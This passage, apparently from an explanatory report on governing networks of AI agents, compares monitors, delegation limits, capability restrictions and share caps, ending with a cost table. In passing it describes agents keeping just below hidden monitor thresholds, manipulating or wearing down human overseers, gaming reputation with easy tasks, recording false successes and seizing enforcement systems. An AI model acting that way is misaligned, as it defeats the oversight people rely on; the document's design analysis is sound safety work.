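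An honest upgrade can also cause a sudden rise in success rates. Suppose a monitor flags any agent with a long-run success rate of 70% that succeeds on at least 19 of 20 new tasks. It would flag J after its upgrade to 95% about 74% of the time, and an unchanged agent less than 1% of the time. But quarantining J would keep it from working just when it had become most useful. Freezing J's permissions while testing it would waste less of its ability. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests matching such tests to the risk. Agents in high-risk sectors might have to pass tests in a sealed environment first, while those in low-risk sectors might not.

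Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the market proposal. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so monitors would have to hide and change the thresholds, which would make it harder for honest operators to avoid triggering one by accident. Agents could overwhelm or manipulate human overseers, and powerful people or the agents themselves might gain control of the enforcement system. Safety checks could also put careful agents at a commercial disadvantage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which responds to this proposal, calls for certification that doesn't accidentally penalise those who comply.

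*Intelligent AI Delegation* mainly proposes limits on authority. Whoever delegates a task would decide how much freedom to give an agent, using verified results, credentials from others and evidence of how the agent worked. Agents that have earned little trust would face limits on transaction values and mandatory oversight, while those with strong reputations would work with minimal intervention. For high-stakes tasks, even trusted agents would receive permissions only for the duration of the task, sometimes subject to human approval. An agent that passed on part of a task could grant only the permissions that part required. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes one way to implement time limits, in which a human owner issues a particular agent a credential that expires on a set date and that the owner can revoke earlier.

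The delegation framework depends heavily on reputation, and Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Frequent approval requests could also wear people down until they approve without looking, and expensive checks could leave poorer users with less reliable agents. The framework would automatically cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly fell, so a competitor could falsely report failures and cause an honest agent to lose its authority before anyone examined the complaints. Suspending only the agent's riskiest permissions until the complaints were reviewed would reduce the harm.

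Hyland and colleagues would limit the agents themselves by restricting what each one can see, remember, plan or do, according to its task. They would also restrict the orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to the others. An orchestrator that controls every assignment could have more influence than the strongest agent without doing any of the tasks. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow responsibilities, making allocation rules transparent, having several orchestrators check one another, and referring critical decisions to people.

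Hyland and colleagues also discuss objections to this approach. Some tasks need broad ability or one continuous line of reasoning, and a useful skill may be inseparable from a dangerous one. An agent with a limited ability to plan may make short-sighted decisions on a long task. Limited agents might also combine to cause harm that none of them could cause alone. Hyland and colleagues reply that networks should still use more general agents where necessary, but grant that generality deliberately. They accept some loss of general capability for a given amount of computing power. Their position paper doesn't measure how large that loss would be or how much the approach would improve safety.

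*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that developers and regulators reduce the network's dependence on any one system, but it sets no particular limit on an agent's share or authority. They could monitor how central AI systems become to the network, use different underlying models, introduce updates gradually and record which systems depend on which. These measures rely on evidence about the whole network, which no single agent's success rate can provide. The report acknowledges that companies may be reluctant to share information for joint tests, open-source agents are hard to restrict after release, and international oversight has been slow.

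None of the four proposals includes a test of its limits in a large working network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, describes a similar gap in the evidence. It lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including human oversight and least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), but describes practices for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

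### Choosing among the limits

Most networks should start with an exploration floor (a minimum share of tasks for agents other than the leader) and authority tiers based on how much damage an error could do. Both let the strongest agent do most of the work. Independent checks are most valuable where the leader could influence its own record or errors might go unnoticed. A share cap is justified mainly when one agent's failure would be disastrous and a genuinely different agent can take over part of the work. The costs in the table come from the examples above and the earlier example of random investigations.

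| Design choice | Error it reduces | Error it increases | Example cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration floor | Under-weighting an agent that has improved unnoticed | Over-weighting agents that are still weaker | 0.75 percentage points of success for a 5% floor |
| Share cap | Over-weighting a leader that has a hidden fault or a lucky lead | Under-weighting a leader that really is better | 7.5 points for a cap of half the tasks |
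| Authority tiers | Giving a skilled agent more freedom than its conduct and experience justify | Withholding freedom from a new agent that is already reliable | $120 to check 40 refunds at $3 each |
| Independent checks | Over-weighting an agent whose record contains false successes | Under-weighting an agent whose correct work the checker can't follow | $10 per task to investigate a random 5% at $200 each |
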